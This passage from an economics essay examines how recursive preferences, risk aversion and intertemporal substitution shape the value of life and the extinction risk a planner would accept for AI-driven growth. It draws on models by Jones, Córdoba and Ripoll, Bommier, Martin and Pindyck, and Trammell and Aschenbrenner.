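VSL / c = β / [(1−β)(1−γ)] × π^((γ−σ)/(1−γ)) × (V′/c)^(1−σ).

If consumption doubles at every date, V′ doubles as well, so V′/c and the right-hand side stay the same. The VSL therefore rises exactly in proportion to consumption, whether σ is 0.5, 2 or 5. When σ and γ both equal η, the formula gives 1/(1−η) for each discounted year of life, as in time-separable models without ū.

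Córdoba, Ripoll and Yang (2020), in *The Full Recession*, derive a similar formula. In their preferred case, σ is 1 and γ is 0.675. With β = 0.98 and near-certain survival, a life is then worth about 150 years of consumption to rich and poor alike. Under time-separable log utility, by contrast, σ is also 1 but the value of life rises faster than consumption. A substitution elasticity of 1 or less is therefore not enough to make safety a luxury.

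Córdoba and Ripoll regard this as an advantage. In *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity* (2013), they make five complaints about time-separable expected utility:

- People should not care when they learn how long they will live. Yet many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, refuse a test that would tell them whether they will develop it.
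- One more percentage point of survival should be worth the same to a patient with a 5% chance of living as to one with a 95% chance. Córdoba and Ripoll expect people to value survival more when it is scarce.
- The VSL should rise relative to income as people become richer and live longer, whereas they read the evidence as pointing the other way.
- Some people should be so poor that they would rather be dead. One published estimate of d, slightly below a dollar a day, puts more than a billion people in this position.
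- An even larger group should value their lives at less than the income they would lose by dying.

The fourth complaint matters when the standard model is used to measure welfare. Life expectancy fell in some poor countries between 1970 and 2005, and Córdoba and Ripoll calculate that the model counts this fall as a gain.

With d at zero, every life is worth living, which answers the last two complaints. Setting σ above γ answers the first two, because people then prefer to learn about their death late and the factor π^((γ−σ)/(1−γ)) falls as survival improves. At the values Córdoba and Ripoll use, a patient with a 5% chance of living would pay about 100 times as much for an extra percentage point of survival as one with a 95% chance, assuming both have the same consumption and the same future if they survive.

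Those values are σ = 1.25, taken from earlier work, and γ = 0.57, chosen to match an American VSL of $4.5 million. A VSL of $9 million requires a γ of 0.74, and one of about $36 million requires 0.85. They conclude that data on the value of life support a risk aversion below 1, but this follows from their setting d to zero. The VSL then goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so any finite VSL will produce a γ below 1. The calibration is no reason to reject a higher γ in a model where d is positive.

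Their model also predicts a higher ratio of VSL to income in poor countries. For 2005, they calculate a VSL of $26,000 in Zimbabwe and $7.4 million in Luxembourg, or 153 and 105 times income, respectively. Zimbabwe's ratio is higher because people there live shorter lives, which makes survival more valuable. Córdoba and Ripoll likewise attribute rising health spending to an ageing population with fewer years left on average, not to growing wealth.

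The published article, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017), keeps the main argument. It presents recursive preferences as a way to keep the value of life proportional to consumption without implausible results, even when people are reluctant to substitute consumption over time.

A γ below 1 still conflicts with the evidence from asset prices. In *The Full Recession*, Córdoba and colleagues respond by adding a parameter that lets people's aversion to mortality risk differ from their aversion to consumption risk. Raising the aversion to consumption risk from 1 to 20 increases the calibrated aversion to mortality risk from 0.675 to 0.894, still below 1. If the two attitudes really are separate, economists cannot use asset prices to measure how averse people are to extinction.

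### Collapsing utility and dominated choices

Bommier and his co-authors have two main objections to setting d at zero. They first made the case in *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016), which Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand reissued in 2018 as *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life*.

The first objection is that utility is zero under realistic mortality if σ is above 1. In the last year that anyone can live, survival to the next year is impossible, so m is zero. When σ is above 1, a zero at any date makes the value of the whole path zero, however high consumption is at other dates. V is therefore zero in the final year, which makes m zero in the year before, and so on back to birth. The model cannot rank lives because it gives them all the same value.

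The collapse can happen even without a maximum age. If mortality is constant, V stays above zero only when

β π^(−(σ−1)/(1−γ)) < 1.

With β = 0.98 and Córdoba and Ripoll's values for σ and γ, annual mortality has to stay below about 3.4%. In the American data that Córdoba and colleagues use, it reaches about 29% by age 100. Hugonnier and co-authors avoid the problem by assuming that mortality remains low at every age. In Córdoba and Ripoll's 2017 model, health instead declines with age, which reduces the weight on consumption in old age. Bommier and colleagues reply that better health lowers a person's utility in that model when σ is above 1. *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024) finds that preferences of this proportional kind require both σ and γ to be below 1, which means a substitution elasticity above 1.

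Humanity has no known maximum age, so this objection is weaker against a planner who worries about extinction. A permanent hazard of 0.2% a year satisfies the condition even if σ is 2. But the margin is small. With the same σ and γ, a permanent hazard of 1% a year would make every future worthless.

The second objection is that people with these preferences make dominated choices, meaning another available choice would turn out better whatever happened. Bommier and colleagues illustrate this with a cake-eating problem, in which someone divides a fixed amount of wealth between two periods. Suppose a person has $100,000, earns no interest and gives both periods equal weight. They may die after the first, and they leave nothing to heirs.

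If they knew they would die, they would save nothing. If they knew they would live, they would save $50,000, which gives them the same consumption in both periods. Saving more than $50,000 is therefore a mistake in either case. With d at zero, however, the best plan sets the ratio of second-period to first-period consumption at

c₁/c₀ = π^(−(σ−1)/(σ(1−γ))).

When σ is above 1 and γ is below 1, this ratio is greater than 1, and it rises as survival becomes less likely. The table uses σ = 1.25 and γ = 0.57 for the recursive case and η = 1.25 for the time-separable case.

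| Chance of survival | Saving, recursive with d = 0 | Saving, time-separable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $58,000 | $36,500 |
| 10% | $74,500 | $13,700 |
| 1% | $89,500 | $2,500 |

A person with a 1% chance of surviving to the second period saves nearly 90% of their money for it, because a low chance of survival enters the recursion as if it were low consumption in that period. With a 10% chance of survival, the person counts each dollar of second-period consumption as about half a cent. When σ is above 1, they strongly dislike uneven consumption, so they save more to even it out.

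Another example from Bommier and colleagues is closer to the choice of a safety budget. Someone can pay to reduce their risk of death but doesn't know whether they are healthy or sick, which affects how much the spending helps. Bommier and colleagues prove that, if σ differs from both γ and 1, the person may choose one level of spending even though another would be better both if they are healthy and if they are sick. A planner who didn't know how dangerous a technology was could make the same mistake with safety spending.

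A further criticism comes from research on pensions. *Optimal post-retirement investment under longevity risk in collective funds* (2024) defines a person's satisfaction as the quantity that adds up over time when there is no risk. Someone with time-separable preferences is neutral about gambles over satisfaction, while someone whose γ is below their σ seeks them out. In all of Córdoba and Ripoll's calibrations, γ is below σ, so by this measure their model describes people who like risk.

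Córdoba and colleagues concede in *The Full Recession* that utility is zero when death is certain by some age, d is zero and σ is at least 1. They therefore assume that after age 99 people have a small, constant chance of surviving each additional year. When they instead let everyone die by a fixed age and give death a small positive value from then on, their estimates of what people would pay to avoid the COVID-19 pandemic hardly change. The version published in 2024 still uses non-expected utility.

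This response deals with the collapse of utility but not with the cake-eating problem when σ is above 1. Their preferred value, σ = 1, does better. It makes the exponent in the saving formula zero, so the person saves $50,000 whatever the chance of survival. Ignoring the chance of dying is odd, but the choice is not dominated. The value of life is still proportional to consumption at σ = 1, so the claim that a low substitution elasticity is not enough to make safety a luxury holds up against both objections, as long as survival is always possible.

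### Giving death a positive, finite value

If d is positive and finite, people can have γ above 1 and still want to live, provided their future is better than d. Wealth then affects how much they have to lose. The next table shows how a 10% risk of death changes m, the certainty equivalent of the future, compared with no risk. Steady consumption at today's American average is set to 1, and the last row uses d = 1/7, which matches Jones's calibration for η = 2.

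| Treatment of death | Future worth 1 | Future worth 2 | Future worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, death term dropped | +11% | +11% | +11% |
| γ = 0.57, d = 0 | −22% | −22% | −22% |
| γ = 2, d = 1/7 | −38% | −57% | −87% |

In the first two rows, the share of the future's value that the danger destroys doesn't depend on wealth, but in the last row it grows as the future gets richer. With γ = 2, a 10% chance of an outcome worth one seventh keeps m below 1.43 however large V′ becomes. A planner facing that risk would therefore prefer a safe future with 1.5 times today's consumption to a risky one with unlimited consumption.

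A positive d also has an effect if γ is below 1, but a limited one. The loss from a given risk rises with wealth towards the loss people would suffer if d were zero, but can't exceed it. With γ = 0.57, the loss from a 10% risk of death is never more than 22%.

With this approach, V is no longer proportional to consumption, which makes the model harder to solve. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2020), in *Value of Life and Annuity Demand*, instead leave the value of death unchanged and add a constant to the utility of being alive. They find that when σ exceeds γ, making life more enjoyable in itself can paradoxically reduce what people would pay to extend it.

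Córdoba and Ripoll's objection about poverty applies fully to a positive d. If d is one seventh of average American consumption, it is about $16 a day, and the model implies that anyone who expects to live permanently on less would be better off dead. That is hard to accept as a judgement about individual lives, but it matters less in a model of extinction with one representative person, whose consumption starts well above d and usually grows.

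A positive d does not rule out dominated choices either, although it makes them less likely in the cake-eating problem. The best plan there satisfies

(c₁/c₀)^σ = π (V₁/m)^(σ−γ),

where V₁ is the value of surviving to the second period. V₁ is larger than m because survival is better than death. If γ is at least as large as σ, the right-hand side is therefore no greater than π, and the person saves less than half, as they should. They can save too much only if σ is larger than γ.

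Dominated choices could still arise in other problems. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) shows that Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences with separate parameters rule out such choices in general only when σ is 1. This is one reason Bommier prefers risk-sensitive preferences.

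## Why risk aversion decides one-time gambles

In Jones's model of a single gamble on AI, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows faster forever. Nothing is uncertain after that first moment, so the effects of σ and γ are easy to distinguish when the planner's values for them are set separately. σ determines how good each possible future is, and γ determines how the planner weighs a good future against extinction.

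### Acceptable risk with separate parameters

Suppose consumption starts at c₀ and grows at rate g for ever. To compare this future with others, the planner needs its constant-equivalent consumption, V. In continuous time, V^(1−σ) is the discounted average of c^(1−σ) over all future dates:

V^(1−σ) = r ∫ e^(−rt) (c₀e^(gt))^(1−σ) dt = r c₀^(1−σ) / (r + (σ−1)g).

Solving for V gives

V = c₀ [1 + (σ−1)g/r]^(1/(σ−1)), or V = c₀e^(g/r) when σ = 1.

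Risk aversion doesn't appear, because this future is certain.

If today's consumption is 1 and r is 2%, then with σ = 2, growth of 2% a year is as good as steady consumption of 2, and growth of 10% is as good as steady consumption of 6. With σ = 3, these equivalents fall to 1.7 and 3.3. Growth makes the distant future rich but leaves the early years almost as poor as before, and a planner with a higher σ minds those poor years more.

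Now let V₀ be the value of the future without AI and V₁ its value if AI succeeds. At the acceptable risk p*, the planner is indifferent between the safe future and the gamble:

V₀^(1−γ) = (1−p*) V₁^(1−γ) + p* d^(1−γ).

Rearranging gives the acceptable risk:

p* = [V₀^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)] / [d^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)].

When γ = 1, this becomes p* = log(V₁/V₀) / log(V₁/d).

Jones's calibration for η = 2 corresponds to σ = γ = 2 and d = 1/7. With V₀ = 2 and V₁ = 6, the formula gives (1/2 − 1/6)/(7 − 1/6), or 4.9%, which is the figure Jones reports for 10% growth. The two formulas agree whenever σ and γ both equal η. In that case Jones's welfare function is

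U = [d^(1−η) − V^(1−η)] / [(η−1)r],

and substituting it into p* = 1 − U₀/U₁ gives the formula above. With Jones's other values of d, the formula also reproduces 1.9% for η = 3 and about 36% for log utility.

The formula treats ordinary deaths as part of r, so they don't make society's future uncertain. It also assumes that r is the same with and without AI, so it doesn't cover an AI that lengthens lives, because the two futures would then differ in mortality as well as consumption.

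### How acceptable risk changes with wealth

Suppose society becomes x times richer, so that consumption at every date is x times higher on both paths, while d stays the same. V₀ and V₁ both rise by the factor x. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by x^(1−γ) leaves

p* = [V₀^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)] / [(d/x)^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)],

where V₀ and V₁ are still the original values. Wealth now appears only in d/x. The prize from AI is the same in proportion to what society already has, but death is further below it.

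If γ is above 1, (d/x)^(1−γ) grows without limit as society gets richer. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to x^(−(γ−1)). With γ = 2, a society ten times richer accepts about a tenth of the risk. If γ = 1, the denominator grows only with the logarithm of x, so p* still falls to zero but very slowly. If γ is below 1, (d/x)^(1−γ) shrinks to nothing, and p* settles at

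1 − (V₀/V₁)^(1−γ),

which is always positive.

The table shows the acceptable risk for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, with r = 2% and d = 1/7.

| γ | σ | Today's wealth | 10 times richer | 100 times richer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 0.48% | 0.048% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5.0% | 0.50% | 0.050% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 66% | 53% | 44% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% |
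| 0.5 | 0.9 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When γ = 2, wealth makes the planner more cautious at the same rate whether σ is 2 or 0.9. When γ = 0.5, wealth makes little difference for either value of σ. But σ can greatly affect how much risk the planner accepts at a given level of wealth. With γ = 0.5, the acceptable risk today is 50% if σ is 2 and 96% if σ is 0.9.

A very high σ can make even a planner with low risk aversion look cautious. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 10, the acceptable risk is about 12% today because the planner puts little value on growth that comes late. But the acceptable risk never falls below about 8%, however rich society becomes.

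Because every planner has the same d, they don't all place the same value on life today. At steady consumption of 1, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the planner with γ = 2, but about two to the planner with γ = 1. A different d would change the percentages at today's wealth but not the limits in the last column.

Patience works much like wealth. With σ = 2, lowering r from 2% to 0.5% raises V₀ from 2 to 5 and V₁ from 6 to 21, so society has more to lose. The acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to 2.2% if γ is 2, but it rises from 50% to 56% if γ is 0.5, because the larger prize then outweighs the larger loss. Jones's finding that a patient planner accepts almost no risk for faster growth therefore depends on γ being above 1.

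### The index that ranks lotteries over lifetimes

The same reasoning applies beyond Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences. Suppose a planner ranks one-time lotteries by the expected value of some increasing function φ(V), where V is the steady consumption level that is as good as a whole future. The acceptable risk is then

p* = [φ(V₁) − φ(V₀)] / [φ(V₁) − φ(d)].

The planner's attitude to uneven consumption affects V₀ and V₁, but once those values are known, p* depends only on φ. The numerator is the gain from a better future, and the denominator is the gain from having that future at all. As society gets richer, p* falls to zero if the numerator becomes negligible compared with the denominator.

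That happens if φ has an upper limit, as it does when γ is above 1. It also happens if φ is the logarithm, which has no limit but grows so slowly that, once V is large enough, tripling it raises φ by only a tiny percentage. It doesn't happen if φ is a positive power of V, as it is when γ is below 1. In general, the result depends on the curvature of the index that ranks lotteries over constant lifetime paths. Under Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, γ alone determines that curvature.

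For small gains, p* is approximately the proportional gain in V divided by

[(V/d)^(γ−1) − 1] / (γ−1).

This is Jones's value of a year of life, v(c), with γ in place of η and V in place of c. If γ is below 1, this value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so the price of safety stops rising relative to consumption.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, use the same idea in a model of climate collapse. They make their planner more risk-averse by applying a concave function to lifetime utility, which changes how the planner ranks gambles but not how it chooses between certain paths. In their model, however, the curvature of φ comes partly from that function and partly from the utility of consumption at each date, which also governs substitution. A condition on γ alone would therefore leave out part of the reason their planner is cautious.

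The principle also implies that curvature means risk aversion in two of Jones's other models, the Russian-roulette model and the model of how long to run a dangerous AI. In both, consumption never varies within a life, so V equals c and σ has no effect. The planner who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction and the one who accepts 4% therefore differ only in their risk aversion.

Both risk aversion (γ) and σ matter when growth arrives over time. Under time-separable utility, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 36% to 4.9%. If d adjusts so that a year of life at today's steady consumption is always worth six years of consumption, raising only σ lowers the acceptable risk to 14%, while raising only γ lowers it to 5.2%. Most of Jones's result therefore comes from risk aversion, although σ has a sizeable effect when γ is low.

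### A test with infinite consumption

An AI that makes consumption infinite immediately is an extreme test, because V₁ is then infinite for every value of σ. If γ is above 1, V₁^(1−γ) is zero and the formula becomes

p* = (d/V₀)^(γ−1).

With σ = γ = 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%, as in Jones's model. Jones writes the same result as a product of two fractions:

p* = 1/[1 + (η−1)v] × 1/[1 + (η−1)g/r],

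where v is today's value of a year of life and g is growth without AI. Once the parameters are separate, the first fraction depends on γ. The second, which adjusts for ordinary growth, becomes V₀^(−(γ−1)) and depends on both.

With γ = 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption is 8.2% if σ is 3 but only 3.6% if σ is 0.5. The planner with the lower σ is more willing to wait for ordinary growth and so has less to gain from AI. When r is 2% and σ is 0.8 or less, the planner also regards 10% growth as infinitely valuable, because the distant future outweighs everything else. But with σ = 0.5 and γ = 2, the acceptable risk for 10% growth is still 3.6%, because even an infinite gain justifies only a limited risk when γ is above 1.

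If γ is 1 or less, φ has no upper limit and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, whatever σ is. When γ and σ are separate parameters, Jones's objection to accepting such risks therefore supports a γ above 1 but doesn't support any particular value of σ.

Someone could accept that conclusion and still find γ = 1 reasonable for large but finite prizes. With σ = 2 and d = 1/7, the planner with γ = 1 would accept a 90% risk only if success were as good as steady consumption at about 41 billion times today's level.

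The result also depends on infinite consumption arriving immediately. Suppose it arrives after ten years, consumption grows at 2% until then, and the risk of extinction still comes at the start. If σ is 2, V₁ is only about 6.1, because no amount of later consumption can fully make up for ten ordinary years. A planner with γ = 1 then accepts a risk of up to 30%, whereas the same planner would accept any risk below 100% for an immediate singularity. If σ is 1 or less, V₁ is infinite despite the wait, and the planner again accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Even when σ makes the value of a future infinite, γ determines whether the planner would accept any such risk to reach it.

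### Catastrophes that take a share of consumption

All these results assume that d stays fixed as society gets richer. Many economic models of catastrophe instead assume that the loss is proportional to consumption.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would leave society with a fraction q of what it would have had without AI. Replacing d with qV₀ gives

p* = [V₀^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)] / [(qV₀)^(1−γ) − V₁^(1−γ)].

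If society becomes x times richer, every term changes by the same factor, so wealth cancels out. With σ = γ = 2 and q = 1/14, the acceptable risk is 4.9% today, the same as with d = 1/7. It is still 4.9% when society is ten or a hundred times richer, whereas with a fixed d it would fall to 0.48% or 0.048%. Risk aversion still affects how much risk the planner accepts, but no value of γ makes safety a luxury.

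The best-known model of this kind is by Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*. Catastrophes in their model strike at random at an average rate λ and can happen repeatedly. Each one permanently reduces consumption to a random fraction z of its previous level. Otherwise consumption grows at rate g, and the planner discounts future utility at rate ρ. Martin and Pindyck ask what share of consumption, w, society would give up for ever to eliminate the threat. With time-separable utility, curvature above 1 and only one kind of catastrophe, their equations give

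w = 1 − { 1 − λ(E[z^(1−η)] − 1) / [ρ + (η−1)g] }^(1/(η−1)).

The level of consumption doesn't appear, so a society would pay the same share however rich it became.

That share can still be large. Martin and Pindyck consider a mega-virus that strikes every 50 years on average and does as much harm as losing a sixth of consumption. With ρ and g both at 2%, the formula gives a willingness to pay of 12.5% when η is 2. Adding six other threats, including climate change and nuclear terrorism, raises it to 15.9%, or to 30.9% if η is 4.

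Their main result is that society should not always prevent every catastrophe that looks worth preventing. In a two-period example with η = 2, each of two future disasters would halve consumption. Society would pay 40% of its consumption to avert either one while the other remained. If averting each costs 35%, averting either looks worthwhile. But once society has averted one, it would pay only 33% to avert the other, so it should avert only one.

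Society's willingness to pay for the second project falls because the first disaster can no longer make the second one worse. The fall is not a wealth effect from having already paid for the first project, since a poorer society in this model would pay the same share for the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have this literature in mind when they contrast extinction with proportional losses. Their argument that growth eventually makes society safer depends on that difference.

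Including deaths in a model isn't enough to create the wealth effect, however. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, study pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They assume that the VSL is always a fixed multiple s of lifetime wealth, and they take s to be about 7 from published estimates. Death is then as bad as a fall in consumption to a fraction

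ε = [1 + s(η−1)]^(1/(1−η))

of its previous level. With η = 2, ε is 1/8, so dying is equivalent to losing about 88% of one's consumption.

If s were 6, ε would be 1/7, the same as Jones's d when consumption is 1. The two approaches can therefore give the same value of life today but different values in richer societies. Martin and Pindyck explain that in Hall and Jones's model, unlike in their own, death corresponds to a fixed level of consumption. They say their own assumption would be a problem if they were studying how health spending changes with income, but their model of pandemics gives everyone the same consumption before a catastrophe.

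Applied to extinction, the proportional assumption implies that in a society ten times richer than today's, death would be equivalent to consuming one eighth of the new average, or 1.25 times today's average. People there would have to regard life at today's average American standard of living as worse than death. People's standards rise with wealth, but it's hard to believe they would rise that far.

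If d rose less than proportionally with consumption, the wealth effect would be weaker but would not disappear. Suppose d grows with the square root of consumption. With σ = γ = 2, a society ten times richer would accept a risk of about 1.5%, compared with 0.48% if d is fixed and 4.9% if d is proportional to consumption. As long as d grows more slowly than consumption, the acceptable risk still falls to zero if γ is at least 1 and stays positive if γ is lower.

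The fixed outcome can be something other than death. Bommier and colleagues define a collapse as an irreversible change after which people's welfare no longer depends on anything they did beforehand. This could be the end of humanity or a permanent return to something like subsistence. The formula for p* covers both if d is the level society would be left with. If an AI catastrophe would instead destroy a share of society's wealth and leave the rest usable, the proportional model fits better, and getting richer would not make the planner more cautious.

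## Risk that continues over time

In Jones's single gamble, humanity is either extinct or permanently safe after the first moment. Most dangers last longer. Nuclear weapons, for example, pose a risk every year they exist, and society can decide each year how much to spend on reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this kind of risk. The equations and simulation below come from the December 2024 version of their paper.

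### Why the danger rises and then falls

In their main model, technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that society could consume. The planner chooses what share x of this potential to consume, so consumption is c = Ax. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

λ = λ̄ A^a x^b, with b > a > 0 and b > 1.

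The constant λ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. If *x* stays the same, 1% more technology raises the hazard by about *a* percent, so progress is dangerous unless society responds. Consuming 1% less lowers the hazard by about *b* percent. Because *b* is above 1, safety spending has diminishing returns.

The condition b > a means that a society can lower the hazard as it grows richer without consuming less. Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and technology doubles. If society consumes everything it can, the hazard doubles. If it keeps consumption at the old level and puts all the new capacity into safety, the hazard halves. If a were at least as large as b, the hazard could fall only if consumption fell too.

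A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because it badly needs the consumption and its future isn't yet worth much. The hazard therefore rises at rate ag. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

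Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on η. Once the planner is buying safety, the benefit of consuming 1% more has to equal the cost of the extra danger:

c^(1−η) = bλW.

Here W is the expected welfare of everyone from now on, which extinction would destroy. If η is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks as consumption grows while W approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must shrink as fast as c^(1−η). If η is below 1, W eventually grows as fast as c^(1−η), so the hazard stops falling. With log utility, the left-hand side is constant and W grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t.

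| η | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls at rate (b−a)(η−1)g/(b+η−1) | Positive |
| 1 | Approaches r/[(b−a)gt] | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at (1−η)[r − (1−η)(b−a)g/b]/(b+η−1) | Zero |

With log utility, safety is a luxury and the hazard falls towards zero, but extinction is certain because the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t. Such a hazard adds as much risk between years 1,000 and 2,000 as between years 100 and 200, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. In Jones's Russian-roulette model, log utility is enough for survival only because society can eliminate the danger by stopping growth.

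Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with η = 1.5, r and g at 2%, a = 1 and b = 2. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. They choose the remaining values so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year and a year of life is worth four years of consumption. In the simulation, the hazard peaks at roughly 0.18% a year around year 100, and humanity has about a 65% chance, from today, of surviving for ever.

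Only about three percentage points of the 35% extinction risk come before the hazard peaks. Most of the rest comes during its slow decline. In the long run the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

The speed of the decline depends on b, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set at 2 partly to make the curve easy to see. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending could cut the risk of catastrophe over a decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that b would have to be at least 87 to match this estimate. The long-run decline would then be nearly 1% a year instead of 0.4%. But the estimate is about the first dollars spent on safety, and later spending might not work as well.

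### How faster growth can lower total risk

If the danger depends on what technology exists, society has to pass through every level of technology between today's and a safe one. The risk it takes at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time it spends there. Adding these up gives the total:

X = ∫ λ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the amount by which technology advances per year. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Faster progress raises Ȧ, which reduces the time spent at each level and so reduces X.

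Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a sudden ten-year leap in their simulation. Technology jumps by 22%, and society skips the risk it would have faced over the next decade, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The leap would immediately raise the hazard from 0.10% to 0.12% a year, since society isn't yet rich enough to spend anything on safety. The hazard would have reached 0.12% ten years later without the leap, but people living through it might think it had made the world more dangerous. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

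The planner's response strengthens the effect. If people expect faster growth, their future is worth more, so they are willing to give up more consumption today to protect it. The hazard can therefore fall before the extra growth arrives.

If technology froze at today's level and the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would eventually go extinct. Slow growth may not prevent this either. With the simulation's values, if technology grows as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, humanity can survive only if k is above 5.

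If η is 1 or less, extinction is certain with or without a ten-year leap. If η is below 1, faster growth may even bring extinction sooner, because a society that stagnated at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology could last longer than one that quickly reached the permanent hazard in the last row of the table.

### When faster growth is not safer

The argument assumes that safety measures keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which they don't. The hazard is the technology level, A, multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)² regardless of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1+t, the total risk is finite. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that extinction is certain. An acceleration that left safety research behind could have a similar effect.

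A planner who undervalues safety could also reverse the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their model gives no reason to oppose regulation of dangerous technology. In the model, growth makes society safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

The case for speed is weaker still if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Building an AI with unknown abilities may be an example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of risk by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the pace of development and ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If society doubles the pace without changing its safety policy, each advance takes half as long, but the hazard during that time is 2^ζ times as high. The total risk of the advance stays the same if ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, and doubles if ζ is 2.

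Safety policy can change this. Once society is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the model as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(η−1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of b and η. A limit this high depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

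If all the danger comes from developing new technology, the safest choice is to stop development completely. If existing technology is dangerous too, stopping leaves that danger in place forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover the case where both are dangerous in a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, the growth rate that minimises total risk is finite, but it stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk. They conclude that society faces no tradeoff below that rate, because faster growth both increases consumption and reduces total risk.

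A pause in AI development can still reduce risk if safety research continues during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the hazard that a month's pause adds with the future hazard that a month of safety research removes. Whether the pause helps depends on its timing and on how productive the research is. In one scenario with a loose ceiling on monthly risk, the best 12-month pause starts about nine months in.

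### Separating the parameters when society controls the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use time-separable utility, so their condition that η must exceed 1 could be about risk aversion or intertemporal substitution. The closest published model that separates the two is by Bommier and colleagues, who model climate collapse with a hazard that depends on the stock of pollution. They avoid Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences because these can produce dominated choices, but these preferences show most directly which parameter the survival condition depends on.

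The first step is to find how V changes over time. Define

M(V) = [(V/d)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1).

As in the one-time gamble, this is the loss from a small extinction risk as a proportion of V, per unit of risk. If γ is 2, d is 1/7 and V is 2, then M is 13, so a 0.1% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 1.3% of V. Shortening the period in the recursion with a death term until it is only an instant gives the law of motion for V, as long as humanity survives:

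V̇/V = λM(V) − r[(c/V)^(1−σ) − 1]/(1−σ).

The λM(V) term appears because the remaining future is worth more once a dangerous moment has been survived. The other term lowers V when current consumption is above V, because a good moment has passed. Without extinction risk, the equation is the standard continuous-time form of Epstein–Zin preferences, which *Investing for the Long Run* (2017) sets out.

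The planner again compares the benefit and the cost of consuming 1% more. The benefit now depends on σ, and the cost depends on γ:

bλM(V) = r(c/V)^(1−σ).

If σ and γ both equal η, multiplying both sides by V^(1−η) turns this into c^(1−η) = bλW, the condition in the original model.

Substituting the planner's condition into the law of motion leaves c/V as the only thing that affects the growth of V:

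V̇/V = (r/b)(c/V)^(1−σ) − r[(c/V)^(1−σ) − 1]/(1−σ).

On the best path, c/V settles at a constant in the long run, so consumption and V grow at the same rate, G. The right-hand side of the planner's condition is then constant too, and so λM(V) must be constant. Setting V̇/V equal to G gives its value:

λM(V) = [r + (σ−1)G]/(b+σ−1).

The planner therefore lets the yearly loss from danger settle at a fixed percentage of V. This requires the hazard to fall at the same rate as M rises, and that rate depends on γ.

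If γ is above 1, M grows in proportion to V^(γ−1), and the hazard falls exponentially. If γ is 1, M is log(V/d), which grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls as 1/t and extinction is certain. If γ is below 1, M can't exceed 1/(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a positive level, so extinction is again certain. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1, whatever σ is.

To find the exact rates, replace x in the hazard function with c/A. The hazard then grows at rate bG − (b−a)g. Since M grows at rate (γ−1)G when γ is above 1, and λM is constant,

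G = (b−a)g/(b+γ−1),

and the hazard falls at rate (γ−1)G. For γ of 1 or less, the growth rate of M approaches zero, so G is (b−a)g/b. Setting σ = γ = η returns all three of the published results in the earlier table.

A planner with γ = 2 and σ = 0.5 would give humanity a positive chance of surviving forever. With the simulation's values for the other parameters, the hazard would eventually fall by 0.67% a year. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 2 instead, the hazard would settle at 0.5% a year, and from then on humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. A planner can therefore be very reluctant to accept uneven consumption and still let humanity go extinct.

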